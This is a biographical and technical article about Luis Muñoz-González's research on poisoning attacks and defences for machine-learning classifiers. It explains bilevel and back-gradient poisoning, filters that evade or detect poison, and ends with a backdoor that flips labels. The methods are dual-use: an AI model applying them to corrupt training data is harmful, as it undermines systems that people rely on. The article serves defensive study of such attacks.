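# Luis Muñoz-González: career and research on machine learning security

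## Education, career and collaborators

Luis Muñoz-González is a researcher, trained in Spain, who works on the security of machine learning. His main papers concern data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a system learns from, and federated learning, in which many participants train one model together without pooling their data. He wrote most of them at Imperial College London, in the group of Emil Lupu, a professor of computer systems, and by March 2024 he had moved to Telefónica Research in Barcelona. His entry in dblp, a large online bibliography of computer science, lists nine journal articles and eleven conference papers from 2011 to 2024, the earliest of which are not about security.

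### Basic concepts

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer writes. A classifier is a machine learning system that assigns each input to a category. A spam filter, for instance, labels each email as spam or legitimate. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters (its internal numbers) so that its answers match the labels on the training examples as closely as possible. Developers then usually test it on separate data that they didn't use for training.

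In data poisoning, an attacker changes part of the training data so that the trained model makes errors. Muñoz-González and Lupu described a simple case in *The secret of machine learning* (2018), a short article for ITNOW, the magazine of the British Computer Society. A spammer sends emails that mix words typical of spam with words typical of ordinary mail. The filter correctly catches them, but when the operator retrains it on those messages, it starts associating some of the ordinary words with spam and may block genuine email.

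An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters to make a model err while it is in use, without changing the model or its training data. The alteration is often so slight that a person would not notice it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular pattern in the corner of an image. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the model performs well on all other inputs.

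In federated learning, each participant, or client, uses its own data to compute an update to a shared model, and a server combines the updates. Because the clients keep their data private, the server cannot inspect the data behind the updates. The Imperial group's research summary, *Adversarial machine learning*, lists failing participants, biased local data sets and deliberate poisoning as weaknesses of the standard method.

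### Doctorate in Madrid

Muñoz-González received his doctorate from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in 2014, with a thesis that the university lists as *Gaussian processes methods for nostationary regression*. His supervisors were Aníbal Figueiras-Vidal and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla. Lázaro-Gredilla had written his own thesis, *Sparse Gaussian Processes for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2010), under Figueiras-Vidal, so Muñoz-González joined an existing line of work on Gaussian processes. His thesis won an Extraordinary Doctorate Award, according to the biography in the announcement of his University of Manchester seminar, *Machine Learning Under Attack* (2024).

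Regression means predicting a number instead of a category. A Gaussian process approaches the task by placing a probability distribution over whole functions: before any data arrive, the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A covariance function k(x, x′) fixes how strongly the values at two inputs should agree. A common choice, the squared exponential, is

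k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s sets the size of the function's swings and ℓ the distance over which agreement fades. The observations are then y = f(x) + ε, with random noise ε of variance σ². Given the observed outputs **y**, the prediction at a new input is **k**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**y**, where K holds the covariances among the training inputs, **k** those between the new input and the training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The same calculation gives an error bar for each prediction, which is much of the method's appeal.

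These formulas rest on two assumptions. The first is stationarity: the covariance depends only on the difference x − x′, so the function is assumed to behave the same way everywhere. The second is that the noise variance σ² is constant. Neither holds for, say, a series of share prices in which calm months alternate with turbulent ones, and one of his conference papers in 2014 was about forecasting volatility. A modeller can write a covariance function that varies across the inputs, but only if they know beforehand how the data vary. If the noise variance is allowed to change, the exact formula above no longer applies.

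In *Divisive gaussian processes for nonstationary regression* (2014), Muñoz González, Lázaro Gredilla and Figueiras Vidal dealt with both problems by dividing one unknown function by another at every point. The quotient swings widely where the divisor is small and flattens out where it is large, so the model can learn from the data where the behaviour changes. Nobody can compute the resulting probabilities exactly, so they used expectation propagation, a method that substitutes a simpler distribution and refines the fit piece by piece. They checked it against Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow random-sampling method that approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough.

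In a follow-up, *Laplace Approximation for Divisive Gaussian Processes for Nonstationary Regression* (2015), the same three researchers fitted a Gaussian around the most probable solution. This approximation can be inaccurate when a distribution has several peaks, but they showed that this one has a single peak, so the search always ends in the same place. The method required less computation than both earlier methods, and its accuracy was close to theirs.

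### Imperial College London and Telefónica

His first paper with Lupu dates from October 2015. Lupu leads the Resilient Information Systems Security group at Imperial College London, and the group's staff page lists Muñoz-González as a research associate with interests in adversarial machine learning and "security risk assessment with attack graph models". He also helped supervise doctoral students. Javier Carnerero-Cano, who came to Imperial with three degrees from the same Madrid university, names Lupu and Muñoz-González as his supervisors.

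Part of the group's work was done in European Union projects. For CONCORDIA, a cybersecurity project, Muñoz-González worked with the Research Institute Cyber Defence (CODE) to study programs that use machine learning to detect malware. He and Lupu explained the problem in a CONCORDIA blog post, *Securing Machine Learning*. Most research on adversarial examples concerned images, where an attack can be measured by how much it changes the pixels. Malware is harder to alter because a program that evades the detector but no longer runs is useless to the attacker. A realistic test therefore has to change the software itself and keep it working. Muñoz-González studied the same problem in a 2021 preprint with Raphael Labaca Castro, Fabio Pierazzi, Lorenzo Cavallaro and others. He also took part in MUSKETEER, an EU project on federated learning that protects the participants' data.

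The date of his move to Telefónica is less clear. The June 2023 preprint *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) still gives his address as Imperial. The Manchester biography of March 2024 describes him as a senior research scientist at Telefónica Research and lists Imperial as an earlier post, although the introduction on the same page credits him with roles at both. He probably moved between those two dates, but this is not certain because researchers often publish under the address where they did the work. He continued to publish with Lupu after the move, including a 2024 preprint with Dovydas Joksas and Adnan Mehonic on adversarial attacks against networks built from memristors, electronic components that can store a model's parameters as electrical resistance.

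### From network security to attacks on learning

His first security papers applied probability to computer networks. An attack graph maps the steps by which an intruder who has entered one machine could move through a network and take control of others. A Bayesian attack graph gives each step a probability of success that depends on the steps before it. Defenders can then compute how likely an intruder is to reach a given machine, and recompute it when they discover a break-in elsewhere. With Lupu, Daniele Sgandurra and Martín Barrère, Muñoz-González worked on computing these probabilities exactly, in a 2015 preprint that became a journal article in 2019. Exact calculation can require a great deal of computation as a graph grows and its paths multiply. In a 2017 paper with Sgandurra, Lupu and Andrea Paudice, he used approximate methods to gain speed. His thesis had used similar mathematics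 and had also required him to choose between exact answers and ones that took less computation.

His work on detection by machine learning began with ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. In 2016 he, Sgandurra, Rabih Mohsen and Lupu published a study of automated dynamic analysis, in which the analyst runs a suspicious program in a controlled environment and records what it does instead of reading its code. The recorded behaviour can help to tell ransomware from harmless software. By 2018 he was treating the detector as a target for attack. His talk slides from that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list a ransomware data set with 400 features as one of three test problems for poisoning attacks, alongside a spam filter and a task of telling handwritten ones from sevens.

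His best-documented work on adversarial examples is a study of procedural noise with Kenneth Co, who joined the group as a doctoral student in April 2018. They published it with Lupu and Sixte de Maupeou in 2019 at CCS, a major computer security conference. Procedural noise is a texture generated by a short formula. One kind, Perlin noise, comes from computer graphics, where artists use it to make surfaces look natural. The researchers added a faint pattern of this kind to a photograph and looked for noise settings that made an image classifier mislabel it.

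Muñoz-González (2018) described the method in *Adversarial Machine Learning (Part 2)*. In this black-box attack, the attacker sees the classifier's scores but not its inner workings, and can make only a limited number of queries. Only four numbers control the pattern's appearance, so the attacker searches over those instead of over every pixel. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process, the subject of his doctorate, to the results of the queries so far and selects the settings with the largest expected improvement for the next query.

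He and his colleagues tested the Perlin noise attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack needed fewer queries than existing black-box attacks, and a single pattern could mislead the classifier on many different pictures. The Imperial group regards such patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, as more dangerous because the attacker does not have to compute a new alteration for every input. Adversarial training, the standard defence, gave little protection. It adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, which prepares a network mainly for the kinds of alteration the defender included, and Perlin noise was a different kind.

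The group later found that image classifiers that depend more on shape were just as vulnerable as others, but to different noise patterns. This narrowed the possible explanations, because some researchers had argued that classifiers rely too much on texture, which would make them vulnerable to texture-like noise. The group then studied Jacobian regularisation, which penalises a model during training if its outputs react strongly to small changes in the input. In early results, it did about as well as adversarial training or better, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

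### Collaborators

Lupu has co-authored most of Muñoz-González's publications since 2015. After the attack-graph paper, Paudice worked with them both on the 2018 defences that filter or relabel suspicious training data. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu wrote the 2019 preprint on Adaptive Federated Averaging, a method for learning with unreliable participants. Carnerero-Cano led the studies of how regularisation affects poisoning, together with Phillippa Spencer of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

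dblp lists only one paper that Muñoz-González wrote with Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari, the 2017 study of poisoning by back-gradient optimisation. Lupu, Paudice and others were also co-authors. Biggio had led the 2012 work that first treated the poisoning of a common type of classifier as an optimisation problem, and the 2017 paper extended that approach to neural networks.

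He worked with a wider group of collaborators on his federated learning papers. He studied peer-to-peer versions with Han Wang, David Eklund and Shahid Raza, partly for detecting anomalies in networks of connected devices. He also wrote about robust aggregation for healthcare with Daniel Rueckert, Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach and others.

### Public statements on risk

Muñoz-González has explained his view of the risks most plainly in what he and Lupu wrote for general readers. In their ITNOW article, they first mentioned successes such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Their first example of a weakness was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter at about the same time and withdrew after 16 hours. Tay learned from its conversations, and after users sent it offensive messages, it began to post racist and sexist ones. Muñoz-González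 and Lupu presented this as data poisoning in practice. It is a fair but crude example of learning from untrusted sources. Tay's users needed no knowledge of the algorithm, whereas the attacks in Muñoz-González's research papers use the mathematics of the learning algorithm to choose the most damaging examples.

They also argued that such weaknesses could earn criminals large profits, and that corrupting even a small part of the training data can sometimes make a system unusable. In the later post for CONCORDIA, they also pointed to physical danger. Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab had reported in 2019 that a few small stickers on the road could make Tesla's driving software steer into the oncoming lane.

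Muñoz-González and Lupu's most consequential claim is that accuracy on held-out data, the usual test of a model, is no longer a valid measure once a clever adversary is present. Held-out data show how a model handles typical inputs, but an attacker looks for untypical ones. In a December 2018 talk, Muñoz-González called for new ways of designing and testing learning systems, and for worst-case analysis. He also warned that published defences sometimes fail when an attacker targets the defence itself. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that worst-case analysis assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model and any defence in use, and they called those assumptions "unrealistic in most cases".

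## Computing worst-case poisoning attacks, and the effect of regularisation

Adding randomly mislabelled examples is a weak test of a learning system, because a determined attacker would choose more harmful ones. To find out how much damage poisoning can do, researchers try to compute the training points that hurt a given model most. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) extended this calculation to neural networks in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, presented at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security. They gave PDFRate as one example of an exposed system. It is an online detector of malicious PDF files that lets users correct its verdicts, so a dishonest user could gradually spoil it by submitting false corrections.

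### Poisoning as a bilevel problem

The attacker chooses the poisoning points, and the learner then trains on clean and poisoned data together. This is bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. If D is the clean training data and P the set of poisoning points, the attacker's problem is

maximise V(w\*) over P, where w\* minimises F(D ∪ P, w) over w.

Here w stands for the model's parameters, F for the training loss (a measure of error on the training data) and V for the loss on separate, clean validation data. The attacker can raise V only by changing what the learner learns. The points in P must also stay within the range of valid data, so a pixel, for example, cannot be brighter than white.

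As a simple example, suppose a learner estimates the mean w of ten numbers by minimising F = ½Σ(w − xᵢ)². Nine of the numbers are clean and average 0, and the attacker has placed the tenth at 10, so the estimate is 1. With a validation loss of ½w², the loss is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to w is 1. Moving the poisoning point by one unit moves the estimate by 0.1, so the gradient of the validation loss with respect to that point is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Because the gradient is positive, the attacker can increase the loss by moving the point up until it reaches the limit of valid data.

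Earlier attacks of this kind dealt only with two classes, where an example can be misclassified in only one way. With more classes, an attacker may care which mistakes the model makes. In an error-generic attack, the attacker wants as many mistakes as possible, of any kind, and so maximises V as above. In an error-specific attack, the attacker wants particular mistakes, such as 8s classified as 3s, and so gives the validation examples the desired wrong labels and minimises the loss on them.

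### Back-gradient optimisation

For most models, no simple formula tells the attacker how the trained parameters will change when a poisoning point moves. Earlier researchers relied on the fact that the gradient of F with respect to w is zero once training has finished. Differentiating that condition gives the gradient for a poisoning point x:

∇ₓV = −(∇ₓ∇_w F)(∇²_w F)⁻¹ ∇_w V.

The Hessian, ∇²_w F, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In the example of the mean, the three factors are −1, 1/10 and 1, which again gives 0.1.

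This formula works reliably when the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because any point where the gradient is zero is then a minimum. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and developers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The calculation also takes a lot of memory and time for large models. With p parameters, the memory needed for the Hessian grows with p² and the time to invert it with p³. One network in the 2017 paper had more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian would have had about 200 billion entries. Researchers could avoid the inversion with an iterative solver, but they still had to train the model almost to completion to compute each gradient.

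Back-gradient optimisation avoids both requirements by treating training as a fixed number of steps and applying the chain rule to them in reverse. Other researchers had developed the technique for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. Suppose the learner in the example starts from 0 and uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.05. Each step replaces w with ½w + ½, so the first three estimates are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A one-unit change in the poisoning point adds 0.05 to the estimate at every step, and each step also halves the effect carried over from earlier steps. After three steps, the total effect is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.0875, and the gradient of the validation loss is 0.875 × 0.0875, or about 0.077. After ten steps the gradient is 0.0998, close to the exact 0.1, so the attacker can get a good gradient without finishing training.

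An ordinary backward pass would need to store the parameters from every step, which takes too much memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimisation instead recovers them by undoing the steps one at a time. In the example, the value before the current w was 2w − 1. The method requires smooth updates that a computer can trace backwards, as in gradient descent with a fixed step size. It doesn't build the Hessian, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

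### Results on small data sets

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested the method on spam and ransomware. From a collection of 4,601 emails, they used only 100 for training and 400 for validation, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They attacked two linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and a small neural network with ten neurons in its hidden layer. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the linear classifiers' error rose to as much as 30% and the network's to as much as 25%. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

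These samples were very small, which probably made the attacks look stronger. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the same proportion of poisoned data does less damage when the training set is larger.

The researchers then attacked logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. They trained it on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the error-generic attack, less than 6% poison almost doubled the error rate, a much larger effect than random label flips had. In the error-specific attack, they tried to get 8s classified as 3s. Less than 4% poison raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labelled as 3s. The error on 3s also rose slightly, and the other digits were largely unaffected.

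They also studied transferability, the extent to which points computed against one model harm another. It matters because an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can compute points against a substitute. On the spam and ransomware data, points computed against one linear classifier harmed the other about as much. They harmed the neural network less, but still noticeably. Points computed against the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers.

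The attack was much less successful on a deep network. The researchers tested it on a convolutional network, a type designed for images, using three of the ten digits. They added ten poisoning points to 1,000 training images and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% when labels were flipped at random. Poisoning points made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those made for the network harmed logistic regression no more than random flips did.

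The researchers nevertheless concluded that "neural networks can be significantly compromised" by an attacker who controls a small fraction of the data. Their evidence supports this for the ten-neuron network, if 15% counts as a small fraction, but not for the convolutional network. They did show that an attacker can compute poisoning points through all the layers of a deep network, which they believed nobody had done before. They acknowledged that they had not tested deep networks extensively and that such networks might be more resilient.

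### Later attacks on deep networks

Progress in attacking deep networks was slow. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, described existing attacks on overall accuracy as "relatively ineffective" against modern models. With poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data, one of the best earlier attacks lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by only 1.11 percentage points.

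Their own attack avoids solving the bilevel problem by starting from a set of damaging parameters and looking for poisoning points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data there, so that training tends to settle nearby. They also proved that, for common classifiers, some target parameters are out of reach until the share of poison passes a threshold, because poisoning points can exert only a limited pull in the necessary direction. Estimating a mean has no such limit, since a single point can move the estimate anywhere if it lies far enough away. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, reaching the target parameters required more poison than clean data. At 3% poison, the attack fell short of that target but still lowered the network's accuracy by 13.73 points.

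Liao, Dangel and Yu also improved the bilevel approach in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), by returning to the Hessian formula that back-gradient optimisation had avoided. They approximated the Hessian layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices, which are quick to invert. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, this cut the time to compute the attack from 21.5 to 6.2 hours and made the attack stronger. The table gives the loss of accuracy from 3% poison in both studies.

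| Model and data | Accuracy without poison | Points lost: Lu and colleagues | Points lost: Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92% | about 23 | 5.4 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99% | 9.6 | not tested |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 13.7 | not tested |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64% | not tested | 3.4 |

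Poisoning can therefore degrade deep networks, although the damage at this level is far from total. Some of the poisoning images behind the larger losses also had pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple check would catch. When Lu and colleagues kept the values in range, the loss for the convolutional network on MNIST fell from 9.6 points to 5.9, and a defence that removes outliers reduced it further to 4.4.

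Liao and colleagues concluded that more complex models are less vulnerable. The MNIST comparison of logistic regression with neural networks supports this, as does the 2017 experiment. But their convolutional network was trained on different data from the other two models, and ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the smaller networks in the 2023 study, so complexity alone does not seem to protect a model.

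*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) presents an attack that exploits a weakness in ReLU, a function that many networks use to set how strongly each neuron responds. Poisoned examples reduced accuracy on MNIST, and the reduction was still substantial after five passes through the training data. Five passes is a short training run, though, and in one variant of the attack accuracy had largely recovered by the end of it.

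### Regularisation as a partial defence

All these attacks depend on a few training points having a large influence on the model. Regularisation reduces that influence by adding a penalty on large parameters to the training loss. In 2015 Huang Xiao, Biggio and others reported that poisoning badly damaged linear classifiers even with regularisation. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González, Spencer and Lupu challenged that result in their study of hyperparameters, a 2023 preprint published as a journal article in 2024. They argued that attacks look too powerful when the strength of the penalty is fixed in advance. Xiao and his colleagues had kept it constant however much poison they added, whereas a developer could readjust it. Muñoz-González's own 2017 paper had also left hyperparameters out of the attacker's problem.

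In the example of the mean, a penalty of ½λw² changes the estimate from 1 to 10/(10 + λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 10. The penalty reduces the attack's effect without adding error of its own only because the clean mean is 0, the value towards which it pulls the estimate. If the nine clean points averaged 4, the poisoning point would raise the estimate to 4.6, and the same penalty would reduce it to 2.3, increasing the error from 0.6 to 1.7.

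A developer with clean validation data would instead choose λ = 1.5, which brings the estimate back to 4. Without the attack, the best choice would be λ = 0, so the right strength depends on the poison. An attacker who expected the developer to adjust λ could put the point at −10 instead. The estimate would fall to 2.6, and no penalty that pulls it towards 0 could raise it back to 4.

To capture this interaction, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the outer problem two objectives:

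minimise V(w\*) over Λ and maximise A(w\*) over P, where w\* minimises F(D ∪ P, Λ, w) over w.

Λ stands for the hyperparameters, which the defender chooses using a trusted set, a small collection of data known to be clean. A is whatever loss the attacker wants to increase. In the worst case they studied, the attacker also knows the trusted set and tries to increase the loss on it. A and V are then the same, and the problem becomes

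min over Λ, max over P, of V(w\*).

Muñoz-González and his colleagues worked backwards through training to compute gradients for the poisoning points and the hyperparameters. They then moved the points to increase the loss and adjusted the hyperparameters to reduce it.

The experiments were much larger than those of 2017. The researchers used pairs of classes from three image collections: 0s and 8s from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training points, and the attacker could replace up to 1,750 (35%) of them. The trusted set held 500 points for the first two tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The models were logistic regression and neural networks with two hidden layers. The networks had either 25,393 or 198,785 parameters.

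For logistic regression, the error rose sharply when the researchers used no regularisation or tuned its strength on clean data before the attack. A very strong penalty limited the damage but made the classifier less accurate without an attack, especially on CIFAR-10. When they tuned the strength on the trusted set during the attack, the error rose only moderately, and accuracy on clean data did not fall. The chosen strength increased with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Results were similar for L2 regularisation, which penalises the squares of the parameters, and L1, which penalises their absolute values.

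The benefit was greater for the neural networks, whose flexibility gives an attacker more ways to distort them. In the 2020 preprint, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues reported that the error of a weakly regularised network rose to 12% when 16.6% of its training data was poisoned. With a tuned penalty, the error stopped rising once about 10% of the data was poisoned. The experiment used only 512 training points, and the network took as input features that another network had extracted from the photographs. In both versions of the study, the best penalty grew faster in the later layers than in the first, which suggests the attack mainly affected the later layers.

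The method depends heavily on the trusted set. Developers often tune hyperparameters by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing. If the training data are poisoned, the held-back parts are too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues considered a small clean set realistic because an organisation can often vouch for a few of its data sources. They assumed that the attacker could read this set but not alter it.

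With tuned regularisation, a smaller trusted set gave lower error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a larger one gave lower error on CIFAR-10. One reason a larger set can do worse is that the attacker uses the same set to compute the poisoning points, and more trusted data makes those points more effective on new data. The researchers did not compare regularisation with more specialised uses of trusted data, such as learning how much weight to give each training example. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) recommended that organisations training on untrusted data adjust their hyperparameters regularly.

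### The case for worst-case testing

These studies assume an attacker who knows everything about the system, which few real attackers would. Muñoz-González and his co-authors made that assumption so that their results would not depend on guesses about what a particular attacker knows. In 2017, he and his colleagues wrote that this approach gives upper bounds on the damage. A system that can withstand an attacker with perfect knowledge should also withstand one who knows less and controls the same share of the data.

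This argument holds only if the researchers have found the most damaging attack, and their methods cannot guarantee that. The bilevel problem is generally too hard to solve exactly, and a gradient-based search can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. In 2017 they also simplified the problem by improving one point at a time and keeping its label fixed. Their measurements therefore give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

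Some poisoning attacks can do much more damage than others to the same model. With 3% poison, the earlier attack that Lu and colleagues used for comparison lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by 2.8 points, while their own lowered it by about 11, even with pixel values kept in range. The moderate errors in the regularisation study also come from testing one method of attack, and a stronger method might do more harm.

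In the regularisation study, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and their co-authors also considered only attacks meant to raise the model's overall error. They left targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to fail on particular inputs, for future work. Other researchers have since questioned how effective targeted attacks are, in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025).

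## Filtering and relabelling suspicious training data

Poisoning points computed only to do damage, like those in Muñoz-González's 2017 attack, tend to look unusual. In 2018, he and his colleagues at Imperial designed two defences that exploit this weakness by inspecting the training data before the classifier learns from it. A year later, they built an attack that could evade the first defence.

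### Discarding outliers

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) illustrated the problem with two clouds of points on a plane, one for each class. The attacker could add one point anywhere inside a fixed square. The attack placed this point at the edge of the square, where it shifted the boundary between the classes considerably but lay far from every other point with the same label.

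To catch such points, the defender starts with a trusted set and splits it by class. A separate detector for each class scores examples by their distance from the trusted examples of that class. The defender sets each cut-off using the trusted examples' own scores, for instance at the value that 99% of them stay below, and then discards any new training example whose score exceeds the cut-off for its labelled class. An email labelled as legitimate therefore has to resemble the trusted legitimate emails. Unlike some earlier defences, this one doesn't require retraining the classifier for every example checked or estimating how much of the data is poisoned.

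The researchers tested five detectors on a linear classifier, using a spam dataset and the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The table gives the classifier's error with one of the detectors that need the least computation, which measures how far an example is from the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted examples.

| Poison added | Spam, no filter | Spam, filtered | Digits, no filter | Digits, filtered |
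|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.6% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On the spam data, the filter removed nearly all of the damage. On the digits, it stopped the error from climbing but left it at almost twice the error without an attack. The choice of detector also mattered more on the digits. A detector that compares how densely points are packed did best on the spam data, but with its strictest cut-off it left an error of 15.5% on the digits. The researchers thought that density was too hard to estimate with 784 pixels per image.

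In these tests, the detectors learned from separate trusted sets that were as large as the classifiers' training sets, with 200 emails in each for spam and 800 examples in each for the digits. A defender with that much clean, labelled data could train the classifier on it directly. The results show that distance separates this kind of poisoned data from genuine data, but they don't show how well the filter would work with the small trusted set the researchers had in mind.

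The filter was less effective against label flipping. With 20% poison, random label flips in the spam data raised the error to 18.0%, and filtering reduced it only to 14.9%. A flipped example is a genuine email with the wrong label, so it often lies fairly close to the class it has been assigned. Label flipping did less damage to an unprotected classifier, but more of that damage remained after filtering. Paudice and colleagues concluded that a worst-case test should cover the whole system, including any filter, because an attack on the learning algorithm alone may produce points that a real system would discard.

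### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) then designed a defence against flipped labels in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. They needed a strong attack to test it against, but could not try every combination of flips because there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 100. Their attack instead flips one label at a time. At each step, it tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that raises the validation loss most. For 20 flips among 100 examples, that means training the classifier 1,810 times.

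The defence looks at the k training examples nearest to each point and finds their most common label. If m of the k neighbours have that label, the rule assigns it to the point whenever

m / k ≥ η,

where η is a threshold between 0.5 and 1. Otherwise the point keeps the label it had.

Suppose k = 10 and η = 0.8, and an attacker has labelled a spam email as legitimate. If nine of its ten nearest neighbours are correctly labelled as spam, the share is 0.9, and the rule changes the email's label back to spam. If only seven are, the share is 0.7, and the false label stays.

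Now suppose that nine of the ten neighbours are also spam emails that the attacker has labelled as legitimate. The share is again 0.9, but the most common label is now the false one, so the rule keeps it. The rule will also relabel the tenth neighbour, a correctly labelled spam email, as legitimate if most of that email's own neighbours belong to the attacker's group.

Paudice and colleagues tested the defence on a breast cancer data set, the spam collection, and the ones and sevens. They trained a linear classifier on 100 examples from each and averaged the results over ten random splits. With 20% of the labels flipped and no defence, the error grew by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its original level on the cancer and spam data and very slightly higher on the digits. The defence slightly reduced accuracy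 when there was no attack, probably because it also changed some genuine labels where the classes overlap.

These tests used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so at this setting the rule replaced every label with the majority label of its neighbours. A higher threshold leaves more genuine labels unchanged, but it weakened the defence on the cancer data because fewer flipped labels had enough neighbours in agreement to be replaced. Using more neighbours (a larger k) worked better against heavy poisoning, while a smaller k worked better when there was little or none. The researchers chose k using a trusted validation set of 100 examples, the same size as the training set.

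The rule requires access to the training examples, so a server in federated learning could not use it against clients that flip labels in their own data. Its more basic weakness, as in the second case above, is that it can fail when poisoning points cooperate. Paudice and colleagues left such attacks to future work. In their 2023 preprint on regularisation, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledged that label sanitisation can fail when poisoning points "collude", and cited Muñoz-González's 2019 paper on generating poisoning data.

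### Poison that resembles genuine data

In 2018, other researchers showed that an attacker could compute poisoning points that evade outlier filters, but the calculation was too slow for many uses. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to produce many such points so that developers could test their systems and filters against them.

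Muñoz-González and his colleagues built on the generative adversarial network, which has two neural networks trained against each other. A generator makes artificial examples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from genuine ones. Their version, pGAN, adds a classifier that represents the system under attack. Training rewards the generator both for examples that the discriminator classifies as genuine and for examples that make the classifier perform worse.

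Stealth and damage are conflicting aims, and a single setting controls the weight given to each. If all the weight is on stealth, the generator imitates genuine data and does no deliberate harm. As the weight on damage increases, the generated points move towards the region where the classes meet, and a filter is more likely to detect them. Developers can vary the setting to test a system against both cautious and reckless attackers.

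The researchers first tried pGAN on handwritten 3s and 5s, with 500 images of each for training. They passed all the training data through an outlier filter like the 2018 one, then trained a neural network on what remained. The most damaging setting in this test raised the error from 2.5% to over 12%, but only when 40% of the training data was poisoned. Because the researchers replaced genuine 5s to keep the classes the same size, this meant that four out of every five images labelled as 5 were fakes, a degree of control few attackers would have. In a similar test with sneakers and ankle boots, the error started at 4.75% and the attack had less effect.

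The filter's results are more worrying. With a cut-off that rejected about 5% of the genuine images, it rejected a smaller share of the poisoning points whenever pGAN gave stealth at least a tenth of the weight. A stricter cut-off, which rejected 10% of the genuine images, also caught a smaller share of the poisoning points. The genuine data include some very untidy digits, whereas the generator mostly avoided unusual shapes. Many of its images looked like a cross between a 3 and a 5, and some of its ankle boots could have passed for high-top sneakers.

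pGAN needed much less poison to cause one particular mistake. With all ten digits and 10,000 training images, 4% poison raised the share of 3s classified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. These experiments used the outlier filter and not the relabelling rule, so they support the warning about colluding points only indirectly.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 images while keeping the poisoned share at 20%. The gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank as the training set grew. They warned that this finding applied to attacks on overall accuracy, and that targeted attacks and backdoors could still succeed against models with large training sets.

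### Checking labels with learned features

The 2018 defences measured distances between raw features, such as pixels or the words in an email. Defences for photographs more often compare features that a neural network has learned to compute, and the comparison may no longer work if the network learned them from poisoned labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measured this effect using FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes labels but not images. Altering 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 could make a network classify 99.7% of trucks as deer when the trigger was present.

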